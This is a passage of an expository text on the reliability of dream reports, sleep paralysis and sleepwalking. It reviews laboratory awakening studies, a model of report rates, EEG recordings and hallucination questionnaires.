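Maury could not tell from memory when his dream had happened, and the first sleep laboratories had the same difficulty. In 1937, Loomis, Harvey and Hobart woke a volunteer from deep NREM sleep by twisting a doorknob. The volunteer reported that "someone had made a noise like a train". They supposed that the sound had entered a dream during a minute of lighter sleep before the volunteer spoke. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a review of studies that wake sleepers and question them, thinks this may be the first confirmed experience from NREM sleep. Both interpretations are possible because the volunteer described the train only after waking.

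### The steps between an experience and a report

Nemeth (2022), in *The route to recall a dream*, separates the production of a dream from its storage in memory and its retrieval on waking. The stored trace must also last until someone asks about it, the person must put it into words, and a researcher must classify the answer. Something different can go wrong at each step:

1. The experience occurs. The error here is one of timing. An experience that began as the person woke up may pass for one from sleep, as the train may have done.
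2. The brain stores it. Storage may fail completely. According to *Increased Awakenings From Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep Explain Differences in Dream Recall*, one model holds that the sleeping brain does not put dreams into long-term memory at all, and that the sleeper must wake up for a while to keep one. People whose sleep insomnia or breathing problems interrupt do recall more dreams, although their disorders could affect recall in other ways.
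3. The memory lasts until the question. It may fade or give way to something newer. People sometimes describe a dream to a researcher at night and have no memory of the dream in the morning.
4. The person retrieves it. A loud alarm or sudden change of state may get in the way, and the person may retrieve an older memory or fill a gap with invention.
5. The person describes it. People leave things out, choose inexact words and differ in how well they observe their own experience.
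6. The researcher classifies the answer. Some studies have recorded only "recall" and "no recall", which puts people who had forgotten a dream together with people who had no sense of having dreamt.

### Why the report rate is not the rate of experience

Researchers usually publish a report rate, the share of awakenings after which people describe an experience. To get from there to how often people were having experiences, they need three other quantities:

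- e is the share of cases in which the person really had an experience.
- s is the chance that someone who had an experience reports one.
- f is the chance that someone who had none reports one anyway.

People with an experience contribute e·s to the report rate and people without one contribute (1 − e)·f. The observed rate r is therefore:

r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Forgetting lowers s. Confabulation and experiences caused by the alarm itself raise f. The older review gave a report rate of 43% for NREM sleep, and the table shows two invented groups of sleepers who would both produce that rate.

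| | Poor recall | Good recall |
|---|---|---|
| Had an experience (e) | 95% | 50% |
| Report an experience if they had one (s) | 45% | 81% |
| Report an experience if they had none (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Observed report rate (r) | 43% | 43% |
| Chance that someone who reports an experience had one | 99% | 94% |
| Chance that someone who reports nothing had one | 92% | 17% |

The report rate is 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.43 for the group with poor recall and 0.50 × 0.81 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.43 for the group with good recall. A researcher who knew only this rate could not tell whether the sleepers were having experiences nearly always or half the time.

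Rearranging the formula gives e = (r − f) / (s − f), as long as s is larger than f. If f is 5%, a report rate of 43% fits any value of e from 40% to 100%. The value is 40% if people report every experience and 100% if they report 43% of them. To narrow the range, researchers need to learn s and f from another source.

The table also shows why a report is better evidence than the lack of one. In both groups, someone who reports an experience very probably had one. Someone who reports nothing probably had one in the first group and probably did not in the second. A low f is enough to make a report convincing unless experiences are very rare, but the lack of a report means little until we know s. Dennett's insertion hypothesis corresponds to setting e at zero, so every report is false and f equals r. The formula allows this, so the case against it has to come from other evidence, such as the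 signals of lucid dreamers.

We can estimate s in a few situations. Volunteers who were already awake when Siclari and colleagues sounded their alarm described what they had been experiencing 96% of the time. Few people doubt that someone lying awake is having some experience, so s in waking is probably about 95%. The French breathing study gives a rough figure for lucid dreams. People remembered the task after 16 of the 21 naps in which the recordings clearly showed them doing it, which would make s about 76%. Those people had unusual dreams, had a task to remember, and kept sleeping after doing the task, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary sleep. Nobody has a comparable figure for f, because estimating it would require researchers to know, without asking, that a sleeper was having no experience.

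### White reports

White reports are hard to place in this scheme. When Siclari and colleagues questioned seven volunteers 741 times, 45% of the answers described an experience, 33% were white and 22% were "nothing". Counting the white reports raises the report rate from 45% to 78%. In the studies that Stucky reviewed, white reports averaged 23.8% of answers from NREM sleep and 7.1% from REM sleep.

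The traditional explanation is that the dream had ordinary content and the sleeper forgot it. *The individual determinants of morning dream recall* (Elce, Bergamo and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. For about two weeks, 204 Italian adults recorded every morning what they had been experiencing just before they woke up. Of the 2,900 recordings, 58% had content, 14% were white and 28% described no dream. People were more likely to report having dreamt after long nights with little deep sleep, and this was equally true of white and full reports. White reports were more common relative to full ones among older people and those who did worse on a test of resisting distraction. This fits the idea that morning sights and thoughts push the dream out of memory.

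The evidence is weaker on whether the dreams were alike. Elce and colleagues measured sleep mainly with a wrist sensor that summed up the whole night, while a white report concerns the last moments of sleep, so nights that looked the same could have ended in a vivid dream or a faint one. The volunteers' scores on tests of visual and verbal memory also did not predict white reports. This counts slightly against an explanation based on memory, unless memory for dreams depends on different abilities.

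The rival explanation is that the experience was faint to begin with. According to *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia*, some researchers now think that white reports may reflect poorer dreams, with brain activity between that of recalled dreams and that of sleep without a report. Some of these dreams might have no images or story. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* traces a similar idea to a psychoanalyst who described "blank dreams", in which the dreamer sees only an empty screen. Someone waking from a blank dream would have little to describe even if they had forgotten nothing.

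The usual wording of the answer makes it hard to tell whether a person forgot the content of an experience or had an experience without content. "I was experiencing something but do not remember what" implies that there was something to remember. A person whose experience had no content could choose that answer or "nothing", but neither would be accurate.

Gentler awakenings might help show whether sleepers who give white reports lost the content on waking or never had any. If they lost it, waking them more gently should turn some white reports into full ones. Stucky found that studies describing their awakenings as gentle had about 7 percentage points more reports with content, which fits this explanation, but the extra reports could have come from people who would otherwise have said "nothing". Only 22 of the 69 studies in the review counted white reports separately, so there is little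 evidence on this question. Each explanation could be right for some awakenings.

### Does "nothing" mean no experience?

In 1957 Dement and Kleitman obtained dream reports after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of those from NREM sleep. Windt points out that researchers at the time gave denials of dreaming the same weight as reports of it, and so concluded that NREM sleep was almost dreamless.

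Two years later another team found that people who recalled dreams on most nights reported one after 53% of NREM awakenings, compared with 17% for people who seldom recalled any. In 1962 David Foulkes replaced "What were you dreaming?" with "What was going through your mind?" and obtained reports from up to 70% of NREM awakenings. The average report rate across studies rose to about 60% by the 1990s, and Stucky finds 59.5% for 2000 to 2024.

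Human sleep can hardly have changed that much in 40 years, so most of the early "no dream" answers probably came from people who would have reported something in a later study. Some of the increase could also come from a higher f, if a broader question led people to report thoughts they first had on waking.

The modern category "no experience" has the same ambiguity. In *A dream EEG and mentation database*, Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) pooled 2,643 awakenings from 20 studies. They use the label when a person recalls nothing and has no impression of having experienced anything. This describes the person's memory, and they acknowledge that the sleeper may have been unconscious or may have had an experience and not recall it.

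Stucky has a good argument that forgetting causes some blank answers. Volunteers woken by hearing their name reported experiences more often than those woken by an alarm, by about 20 percentage points in NREM sleep. The way a researcher wakes someone cannot change what happened beforehand, so e should be the same and the difference should come from s. If f did not change either, then in at least about a fifth of the NREM awakenings by alarm, the sleeper lost an experience they could have described.

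This argument has three gaps. Stucky compared different studies, and laboratories that call people by name may differ in other ways. A friendly voice might also raise f by encouraging people to find something to say. Finally, the 20-point difference is in reports with content, so the lost experiences may have led to white reports instead of blank ones. That would still be forgetting, but it would not tell us what a report of "nothing" means.

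People may also say "nothing" because they don't count what they experienced as a dream. Stucky suggests that sleepers may feel calm, or be aware without being aware of anything in particular, and not recognise this as a dream or even as a conscious state. If asked about dreams, they could truthfully say they had none. If such states exist, some dreamless sleep includes experience. But the evidence for them also comes from reports made after waking, and someone who briefly lay awake feeling calm might mistakenly remember the calm as part of sleep.

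Some blank answers probably reflect an absence of experience. Siclari's volunteers answered "nothing" earlier in the night than they described experiences, at least in N2 and N3. Wong and colleagues found that the odds of reporting an experience fell as NREM sleep deepened. Stucky, using some of the same data, found no significant difference between N2 and N3, with average report rates of 53.2% and 50.8% across the reviewed studies. Even a clear fall would not prove that experience is rarer in deep sleep, because people woken from it are often confused, which lowers s. Siclari and colleagues discarded two interviews because the volunteers were too drowsy to understand the questions.

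Stucky found that volunteers' report rates in NREM sleep varied more than chance, age, sex and study design could explain. Some people may have more experiences in NREM sleep, or they may remember more of them. According to *Alpha reactivity to first names*, comparing people who often recall dreams with people who seldom do cannot distinguish these possibilities. The two groups differ in how much they wake during the night, which suggests a difference in memory. But their sleeping brains also respond differently to sounds, so frequent recallers may produce more dreams as well.

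### How the method changes the answer

Stucky's comparisons show how much the rate of reports with content depends on choices that have nothing to do with the dream itself:

| Condition | Difference in reports with content, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Calling the person's name instead of sounding an alarm | +10.1 |
| Sleeping at home instead of in a laboratory | +14.4 |
| Several study days instead of one | −8.9 |
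| Asking what went through the person's mind instead of what they dreamt | +0.2 (not significant) |

The result for wording is surprising after what happened in the 1960s. Stucky suggests that some laboratories asked about dreams but had told volunteers beforehand that any mental activity counted, so the two questions meant the same thing. The published wording of a question may be a poor guide to what volunteers thought it meant.

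Delay matters because dream memories are fragile. Stucky cites a finding that a sleeper needs about two minutes awake to form a lasting memory of a dream. People also seem to underestimate how often they recall dreams when they look back over longer periods. Elce's volunteers first estimated that they recalled 2.66 dreams a week on average, but their morning recordings gave 5.04. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, since the recordings include white reports. Counting only dreams with content gives about four a week, still well above the estimate. Recording dreams every morning may also have made people pay more attention to them.

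Serial awakening keeps the delay between an experience and its report short. In Siclari and colleagues' procedure, a 1.5-second alarm sounded about 18 times a night, at irregular intervals averaging 23 minutes. The volunteers signalled that they had heard it and lay still with their eyes closed while a researcher questioned them over an intercom. The researcher asked only about the last experience, which made it more likely that the experience had come just before the alarm. The volunteers also estimated how long it had lasted and rated features such as how much it involved thinking or perceiving. Those who reported nothing, or gave a white report, could go straight back to sleep.

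The method gives researchers many reports from the same person in every stage of sleep, but it also disturbs that sleep. The volunteers slept for about five hours a night. Two of the seven described fewer experiences from N2 and N3 over consecutive nights, and both went from no blank answers on the first night to 30% afterwards. Longer intervals made no detectable difference, but they were tested on only one person.

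A morning diary doesn't disturb sleep and is practical for large groups, but it records only what people remember when they wake naturally, usually at the end of the night. People reported "nothing" at similar rates in the diary and the serial awakenings (28% and 22%), but white reports were much rarer in the diary (14% against 33%). We can't use these figures to measure how much people forget, because the two methods sample different parts of the night, and both e and s may differ between them.

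Training can help people to recognise and describe their experiences. Siclari's volunteers practised with the questionnaire at home for two weeks. Only one reported more experiences over the laboratory nights, and only in N2, so any benefit of practice had mostly come before the study began. According to Stucky, another team explained its questionnaire to volunteers in advance and collected many dreams even from N3. Training may also teach people what the researchers hope to hear, which would raise f along with s.

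### Black-and-white dreams and the influence of expectation

People can also base their answers about dreams on what they think dreams are like. For example, Schwitzgebel argued in *Why Did We Think We Dreamed in Black and White?* (2002) that the mid-twentieth-century belief in black-and-white dreams was probably connected with the rise of black-and-white film.

One difficulty was that research methods had changed along with the belief. The early studies used daytime questionnaires, while many later ones woke people from REM sleep. For *Do People Still Report Dreaming in Black and White?* (2001), Schwitzgebel therefore asked 124 Californian students almost the same questions that the psychologist Middleton had asked 277 students in 1942. The share who said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams fell from 70.7% in 1942 to 17.7% in 2001.

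Dreams might have changed, but Schwitzgebel thinks this very unlikely, partly because the old dream reports contain colour words and people in the 1940s saw a coloured world all day. He also raises a third possibility, that dreams usually leave colour unspecified, much as a novel may never mention the colour of a coat. In that case, the students of 1942 and those of 2001 were both wrong about colour in their dreams.

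Schwitzgebel, Huang and Zhou (2005), in *Do We Dream in Color?*, repeated the test in China, where groups of students of similar age had grown up with very different access to colour television and film:

| Group | Saw colours in dreams at least occasionally | Regular access to colour media before age 11 |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2001 | 80.9% | 100% (assumed) |
| China, leading university | 52.2% | 76.1% |
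| China, provincial university | 38.7% | 46.9% |
| China, rural high school | 28.7% | 19.0% |
| Indiana, about 1940 | 29.3% | 0% (assumed) |

The two columns are strongly correlated, but there are only five groups, and they differ in more than television. Within each Chinese group, students who had seen colour television earlier were not detectably more likely to report coloured dreams. Schwitzgebel and colleagues infer that people pick up their group's general view of dreams rather than model their dreams on what they have watched themselves. A 1993 Austrian survey fits this account badly, since only 37% of respondents said they dreamt in colour, long after colour television arrived.

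The questionnaire's wording had a large effect. At the provincial university, 61.3% of students answering one version said they rarely or never saw colours in dreams. Other students in the same classrooms chose between "color", "black and white" and other options, and 68.4% said they dreamt in colour or in both. The phrase "see colors" may have suggested something more striking than an ordinary coloured scene.

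These are general opinions about dreams, and Windt replied that such opinions can be wrong even when a person's reports of particular dreams are accurate. Windt cites one study in which black-and-white elements became much rarer when people described the colours immediately after waking, and another that found no significant difference between general answers and individual reports. But expectation may affect even prompt reports. If a dreamer remembers a coat but not its colour, asking "What colour was it?" could lead them to make one up, even though the dream was real.

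### Solomonova's reply, and what good conditions are

Windt holds that reports collected under ideal conditions are transparent, meaning that researchers can trust them to show what the dream was like. Solomonova, Fox and Nielsen (2014), in *Methodological considerations for the neurophenomenology of dreaming*, largely agree but ask what those conditions are. They argue that a dream may be clear to the dreamer but poorly reported, because people differ in how well they observe their experience and put it into words. The right conditions also depend on the research question. A study of typical dreams needs ordinary sleepers, but to study the full range of possible dreams, they recommend laboratory recording together with training or expert participants, such as lucid dreamers, meditators and people who recall dreams easily.

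Someone can be sincere and have a clear memory but still give a poor description. The proposed remedies, expert reporters and laboratory studies, are less certain to work. Experts often have firm ideas about the states they describe, so their reports may be more detailed without being more accurate. Evidence that meditators observe themselves better comes from studies of waking, when researchers can compare a report with something else. Researchers can measure sleep more precisely in a laboratory, but the setting disturbs sleep on the first night and appears in dreams, and people in Stucky's review recalled more at home.

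Good reporting conditions should raise s without raising f. On the evidence so far, they include:

- Wake the person gently, from a recorded stage of sleep, and leave them lying still for a moment before asking anything.
- Ask first for whatever was last going through their mind, and leave specific questions, such as those about colour, until they have described it freely.
- Explain beforehand what counts as an experience, including thoughts, feelings and awareness without a scene, but do not say which answers the researchers expect.
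- Offer "something, but I can't say what" and "I don't know" as answers separate from "nothing". In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, people who reported no experience or no content also had to say whether they were sure.
- Question the same people while they are awake, to see how often they miss an experience that they almost certainly had.
- Limit the number of nights in a row, and recruit people who have no special interest in dreams if the study is about dreams in general.
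- Keep the person's own words. Wong and colleagues could reclassify old "no recall" answers only where a study had kept the original reports, and elsewhere they had to leave white reports and blank ones together.

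## What happens in the brain during sleep paralysis and sleepwalking?

Researchers can record a person's muscle activity and brain waves during an episode of sleep paralysis or sleepwalking, as well as question them soon afterwards. In both conditions, processes that normally start and stop together no longer do so.

### How the brainstem relaxes the muscles

A muscle contracts only when the motor neurons that run to it from the brainstem or spinal cord fire. During REM sleep other nerve cells stop most motor neurons from firing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Paralysis*, review the pathway, which has four steps:

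1. A small group of cells in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, becomes active. Anatomists call it the subcoeruleus nucleus in humans and the sublaterodorsal nucleus in rats. Its cells release glutamate, which excites other neurons.
2. Their fibres run down to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and to the spinal cord, where the glutamate excites inhibitory neurons.
3. The inhibitory neurons release two transmitters, GABA and glycine, onto the motor neurons.
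4. GABA and glycine make the inside of a motor neuron more negative and its membrane leakier, so signals that would normally make it fire are too weak. The muscle goes slack.

The diaphragm largely escapes, as the eye muscles do, so a person can still breathe.

Most of the evidence comes from animals. *Revisiting Antagonist Effects in Hypoglossal Nucleus* describes how Michael Chase's laboratory recorded from inside motor neurons in the lower spinal cord of cats. The electrical changes these neurons undergo in REM sleep disappeared when the researchers applied strychnine, which blocks glycine. Paralysis of the jaw muscles seems to depend on both glycine and GABA. According to *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder*, researchers could restore jaw muscle tone during REM sleep only by blocking glycine and two types of GABA receptor together.

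Researchers disagree about where the inhibitory neurons that cause atonia are. Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, disabled inhibitory signalling from the medulla in rats. The rats then had REM sleep without atonia and moved violently, much like people with REM sleep behaviour disorder. The team concluded that the neurons are in the medulla, not the spinal cord. But in mouse experiments reported in *Brainstem and Spinal Cord Circuitry Regulating REM Sleep and Muscle Atonia*, atonia also weakened when researchers stopped inhibitory neurons in part of the spinal cord from releasing GABA and glycine. Both groups of neurons may contribute.

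### How atonia can overlap with waking

Neurons that promote REM sleep and neurons that prevent it inhibit each other. Wang and colleagues compare this arrangement to an electronic switch, because whichever group is active suppresses the other. During waking and NREM sleep, the neurons that prevent REM sleep suppress the subcoeruleus nucleus. When a person wakes from REM sleep, the switch normally flips quickly and muscle tone returns at once.

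In sleep paralysis, a person regains awareness but cannot move. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on two kinds of glutamate cell in the subcoeruleus nucleus. One kind activates the cortex during REM sleep, and the other produces atonia, the loss of muscle tone. On their account, sleep paralysis occurs if the cells that produce atonia stay active after the others have stopped.

The overlap can also happen as a person falls asleep. REM sleep usually begins after an hour or more of NREM sleep, by which time the sleeper is no longer aware of the room. But some people occasionally go almost straight from waking into REM sleep, so atonia may begin while they are still aware of their surroundings.

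Wang and colleagues estimate that 30% to 50% of people with narcolepsy have sleep paralysis. People with type 1 narcolepsy have lost most of the cells that make orexin, a chemical messenger that excites the neurons preventing REM sleep. Without orexin, switching into and out of REM sleep becomes unstable. Many people with narcolepsy also have cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone while awake, often set off by laughter or surprise. *REM Sleep at its Core* attributes cataplexy to the circuit that suppresses muscle tone in REM sleep switching on during waking.

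This explanation is less secure for the many people who have isolated sleep paralysis, which is sleep paralysis without narcolepsy, because they have no known shortage of orexin. Wang and colleagues suggest several other faults, including a sudden stop in the firing of brainstem cells that release noradrenaline, but they infer these largely from brain circuits in animals and from cataplexy.

### How common sleep paralysis is, and what brings it on

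Estimates of how many people have ever had sleep paralysis differ widely. Wang and colleagues cite an older review of about 36,500 people that found rates of 7.6% in the general population, 28% among students and 32% among psychiatric patients. Hefnawy, Amer and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence and Clinical Characteristics of Sleeping Paralysis*, pooled 76 studies with about 167,000 participants and found a rate of 30% overall.

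The higher figure is a poor guide to the general population, because the pool included studies of people with narcolepsy, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Studies that find a high rate may also be more likely to be published. When Hefnawy and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate fell to 17%. Estimates also depend on how researchers ask, and studies that used questionnaires the researchers had written themselves gave a lower average, 24%. Far fewer people have frequent episodes than have ever had one. In *A twin and molecular genetics study of sleep paralysis and associated factors*, 29.7% of a British sample had had sleep paralysis at least once, but only 7.9% had it several times a year.

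Hefnawy and colleagues also found that 72% of about 26,000 people with sleep paralysis reported no hallucinations, which seems to contradict the common estimate that 75% of episodes include them. Their categories covered only sights and sounds, so they may have missed people who felt a presence or a weight on the chest.

Sleep paralysis is more common in people who are short of sleep, keep irregular hours, have jet lag or are under stress, and it happens most often to people lying on their backs. It also runs in families, and the British twin study attributed about half of the variation between people to genes. Most of the evidence on sleep and stress comes from surveys that questioned people only once. Poor sleep may cause sleep paralysis, but someone terrified by an attack may also sleep badly for fear of another.

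### The recordings

Few laboratories have recorded an episode of sleep paralysis. For *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep*, Herrero, Corfdir and colleagues (2025) recruited people who had sleep paralysis, lucid dreams or similar experiences at least once a week. Ten of them spent four nights each in the laboratory, and the team recorded two episodes of sleep paralysis.

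In 1992 Takeuchi and colleagues provoked sleep paralysis in healthy people. Sixteen volunteers who had each experienced it at least twice spent seven nights in the laboratory. The researchers woke them 40 minutes into a period of NREM sleep, kept them up for 40 minutes with a listening task and let them go back to sleep. They woke them again after five minutes of REM sleep and asked whether they had been paralysed. The 64 interruptions produced six episodes, and in five of them the person had gone straight from waking into REM sleep. A later experiment by the same group produced eight episodes from 184 interruptions.

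These recordings showed a mixture of waking and REM sleep. The muscles were slack, as in REM sleep, but the EEG contained long runs of alpha rhythm, which is typical of relaxed waking. Some episodes met the criteria for REM sleep despite the alpha rhythm, while others counted as waking despite the slack muscles.

Terzaghi and colleagues (2012) recorded an episode of sleep paralysis in one patient with narcolepsy and measured how much of the EEG signal fell at each frequency. They found no statistically significant difference between these measurements and the average of the same patient's measurements from quiet waking and ordinary REM sleep.

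Mainieri, Maranci and colleagues (2021), in *Are sleep paralysis and false awakenings different from REM sleep*, added five episodes from four patients at a Paris hospital. A fifth patient had only a false awakening, in which she dreamed she was lying awake in the laboratory bed, telling herself to go to sleep.

The main difficulty was to establish when each episode began:

- An 18-year-old man had agreed to look left, right, left and right if he became paralysed, the signal lucid dreamers use. He did this in two naps, 30 seconds and 113 seconds before waking.
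- A 27-year-old woman said that her episode began with the first bang of the National Day fireworks at the Eiffel Tower. The fireworks had a scheduled time and the microphone picked them up, so the team could date the start. She woke five minutes later.
- Two women mentioned their paralysis only on waking. The team analysed the 60 seconds before they woke, and acknowledged that this choice was arbitrary.

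The team divided the recordings from the man and the 27-year-old woman into three-second blocks and classed the EEG in each as mainly alpha or mainly theta, a slower rhythm common in REM sleep. They compared these blocks with the same patients' ordinary sleep and waking, and with lucid dreams from four other patients.

| Share of three-second blocks | Sleep paralysis | REM sleep | Lucid REM sleep | Quiet waking |
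|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly theta | 70.8% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 21.2% |
| Mainly alpha | 29.2% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 78.8% |
| Chin muscle atonia | 93.8% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
| Rapid eye movements | 6.9% | 11.9% | 8.4% | 8.1% |

### An awake brain in a paralysed body, or a dream of being awake?

Mainieri and colleagues argue that the brain is dreaming, though partly aware, during sleep paralysis. They reject the standard description, in which the brain is awake but the body still has the atonia of REM sleep. Their reasons are that theta rhythm predominated in their recordings and that all the episodes occurred during REM sleep. A dreaming brain would explain why hallucinations are so common and how the 27-year-old woman could pass directly from paralysis into a false awakening. At the end of the episode she remembered pressing the call button and a nurse coming to touch her hand, but neither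 had happened.

But the rest of her account fits the recording. She said she had tried to make sounds because she could not move. The video shows her lips moving and her eyes opening briefly, and the microphone recorded her moaning. So at least part of her experience matched what her body was doing, and she seems to have heard the fireworks. Hearing them does not prove that she was awake, because some dreamers hear a researcher's voice and answer it. The feeling of paralysis may be better evidence that she was awake. Mainieri and colleagues point out that lucid dreamers do not feel paralysed, although their bodies are. People with sleep paralysis do feel paralysed, which suggests that signals from their muscles are reaching the cortex.

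The table also supports the dreaming view less than it seems to. Mainieri and colleagues compared sleep paralysis with relaxed, eyes-closed waking, when alpha rhythm is strongest. Alpha weakens when people open their eyes, and a frightened person struggling to move may show little of it while fully awake. Even so, the paralysed patients had more alpha than ordinary or lucid dreamers.

An intermediate EEG could mean that the whole cortex is in a state between waking and REM sleep, that it alternates between the two within seconds, or that some regions are awake while others are in REM sleep. Averaging the signal over time and across the scalp gives much the same result in all three cases. Mainieri and colleagues had only three EEG channels, so they could not tell which regions were active.

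Herrero and colleagues used 17 electrodes and suggest instead that sleep paralysis may be a distinct state and not a blend. Both of the episodes they recorded had less theta activity and more fast activity at the front of the head than the same person's REM sleep, and more slow activity than waking. A statistical comparison also separated the episodes from waking, REM sleep and light sleep. The evidence is one episode from each of two people, only one of whom made the agreed eye signal. Muscles and electrical noise also contaminate fast activity more easily than any other part of the EEG.

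These small samples show that a person can have the atonia and much of the EEG of REM sleep, notice that they are paralysed, and carry out an instruction they were given before falling asleep. One well-timed episode is enough to show that this is possible, but it would take many more to show what a typical episode is like. Mainieri and colleagues found statistically significant differences between hundreds of three-second blocks, but the blocks came from two patients and neighbouring blocks are likely to be similar. Several of their patients had narcolepsy or a borderline form of it, whereas Takeuchi's volunteers were healthy, so the laboratories may disagree partly because they recorded different kinds of episode.

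Some researchers have instead looked for differences in people's sleep when they aren't having an episode. *All-night spectral and microstate EEG analysis* (2024), a Czech study, compared 17 people who had recurrent sleep paralysis with 17 who had never had it. Nobody had an episode on the night analysed, but the people with sleep paralysis had more theta activity in both REM and N2 sleep. The difference was not significant under the strictest statistical correction. If it holds up, these people's sleep is unusual even on nights without an episode and outside REM sleep, though we can learn little from this about what they experience when paralysed.

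Much of the dispute depends on what "awake" means. Most of the recorded episodes lack the brain rhythms of ordinary waking, so they do not count as waking by that standard. But the woman who heard the fireworks and felt her own paralysis was at least partly awake in the sense of being in touch with her surroundings. The most defensible description is connected consciousness mixed with dream content, in proportions that probably vary between and within episodes.

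### Sleepwalking and confusional arousal

Sleepwalking usually begins in deep NREM sleep, when there is no atonia to keep the sleeper still. Sleep specialists group it with sleep terrors and confusional arousals as incomplete awakenings. In a confusional arousal, the person sits up or looks around in bewilderment but stays in bed. *Sleep‐related disorders in children* estimates that confusional arousals affect about 17% of children aged 3 to 13 and 3% to 4% of people over 15.

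Electrode recordings from inside the brain and scans of blood flow showed that areas controlling movement became active while parts of the frontal and parietal lobes stayed asleep. Researchers call this local sleep. It helps explain how a sleepwalker can avoid furniture but behave senselessly.

More recent studies have used caps with 256 electrodes, which show local differences over the whole scalp. For *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin recorded people on a normal night and again after 25 hours without sleep, when they also played tones during deep sleep to set off episodes. They recorded 79 episodes in 20 people, many of them sleep-talking. Slow waves at the front of the head were as strong during the episodes as in the same people's ordinary sleep, but those towards the centre and back were weaker, as they are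 when a person wakes. Fast activity resembled that of waking, though muscle movement may account for some of it.

The team suggests that continued slow waves in the frontal lobes, which are important for judgement and planning, might explain why people act on mistaken ideas. However, the team did not test judgement during the episodes and recorded mainly sleep-talking and confusional arousals, which may differ from sleepwalking.

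### What sleepwalkers remember

Most descriptions of dreamlike experience during sleepwalking come from patients looking back over many years. The review *Non-REM parasomnias* found only three studies that had collected such accounts in the laboratory right after an episode.

A team in Lausanne did this on a larger scale for *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*. They called the patient's name as soon as an episode ended and asked what the patient had just been experiencing. After 57 episodes, the answers were:

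| Answer | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| An experience the person could describe | 56% |
| An experience whose content the person could not recall | 25% |
| No experience | 19% |

The same person could give different answers after different episodes. Many described an urgent danger, such as a baby daughter who had fallen out of bed or ladybirds that needed saving. Others had thought about taxes or seen a shower. The Wisconsin participants described mostly neutral feelings. They reported an experience after 61% of the more complex confusional arousals but 33% of the simple ones.

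Behaviour was a useful but unreliable guide to what the person had experienced. It clearly matched the person's description in 47% of the Lausanne episodes that had one. Raters found no match in most of the others, and in two episodes the behaviour and the description were incompatible. Some patients may have described an experience from just after the movement, or remembered only the last part of a longer experience.

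The Lausanne recordings also suggest that having an experience and remembering it depend on different brain activity. In the 20 seconds before patients moved, slow waves were weaker at the back of the brain if they later reported an experience than if they reported none, even when they could not recall its content. When they could recall it, a region that probably included the right hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, had been more active before the movement, and slow waves were weaker over much of the frontal and parietal lobes during the episode. This fits the idea that some white reports follow a real experience that the brain failed to store. But there were only 11 episodes with no reported experience, from seven people, and none of the patients got out of bed.

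### Movement, awareness and memory

Sleep paralysis and sleepwalking separate the same abilities in different ways:

| | Sleep paralysis | Sleepwalking and confusional arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source | REM sleep | Deep NREM sleep |
| Movement | Eyes and breathing, sometimes faint sounds | From looking around to leaving the house |
| Awareness of the surroundings | Often considerable, mixed with hallucinations | Enough to handle objects, often with a mistaken idea of what is happening |
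| Memory | Usually vivid | Detailed, vague or absent |

Recorded cases of sleep paralysis are remembered more often than recorded cases of sleepwalking, partly because of how doctors find them. Sleep paralysis is usually discovered only because someone remembers it, so a person who was briefly aware and paralysed, then fell back into REM sleep and forgot, would not be counted. Sleep paralysis may therefore be forgotten more often than anyone knows. Relatives or a camera can detect sleepwalking, so researchers also learn about episodes the sleepwalker has forgotten.

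The difference in movement is better established. The man who signalled with his eyes had an experience that nobody watching his body could have detected. Patients reported no experience after 11 of the Lausanne episodes, yet they showed signs of surprise in ten of these, such as a startled movement or a puzzled look, and talked in nine. One man sat up in bed with a frightened face and said afterwards that he had only turned over. The video shows that he was wrong about the movement, but it cannot show whether he had been afraid.

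## What do sleep paralysis and dreams show about how the brain builds experience?

Most of what researchers know about the hallucinations of sleep paralysis comes from questionnaires, because a camera can show that a sleeper lay still but cannot record the feeling that someone else is in the room. The psychologist J. Allan Cheyne, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, has collected thousands of these questionnaires.

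### Three groups of hallucination

Cheyne, Rueffer and Newby-Clark (1999), in *Hypnagogic and Hypnopompic Hallucinations during Sleep Paralysis*, asked 1,273 students whether they had ever been briefly unable to move while falling asleep or waking up. The 360 who said yes then rated the intensity of nine experiences. The team used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together from person to person, and found three groups of experiences. The table gives the loadings, which show how closely each rating follows each group, where near 1 means very closely and near 0 means not at all.

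| Experience | Intruder | Incubus | Unusual bodily experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a presence | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Seeing something | 0.76 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Hearing something | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Pain | 0.16 | 0.76 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty breathing | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Pressure on the chest or elsewhere | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Floating | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
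| Leaving the body | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The same groups of experiences appeared among 392 people who answered on the web. The web version also asked about bliss, which tended to occur with floating and leaving the body. In another web sample of 407 people, a model with three related groups fitted the ratings much better than a single scale of severity.

The intruder and incubus groups had a correlation of 0.64 with each other and about 0.35 with the floating group. A person who senses an intruder is therefore quite likely to feel crushed as well, as the man in the Indian clinic did when an unknown woman stood by his bed and throttled him.

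### What might cause each group

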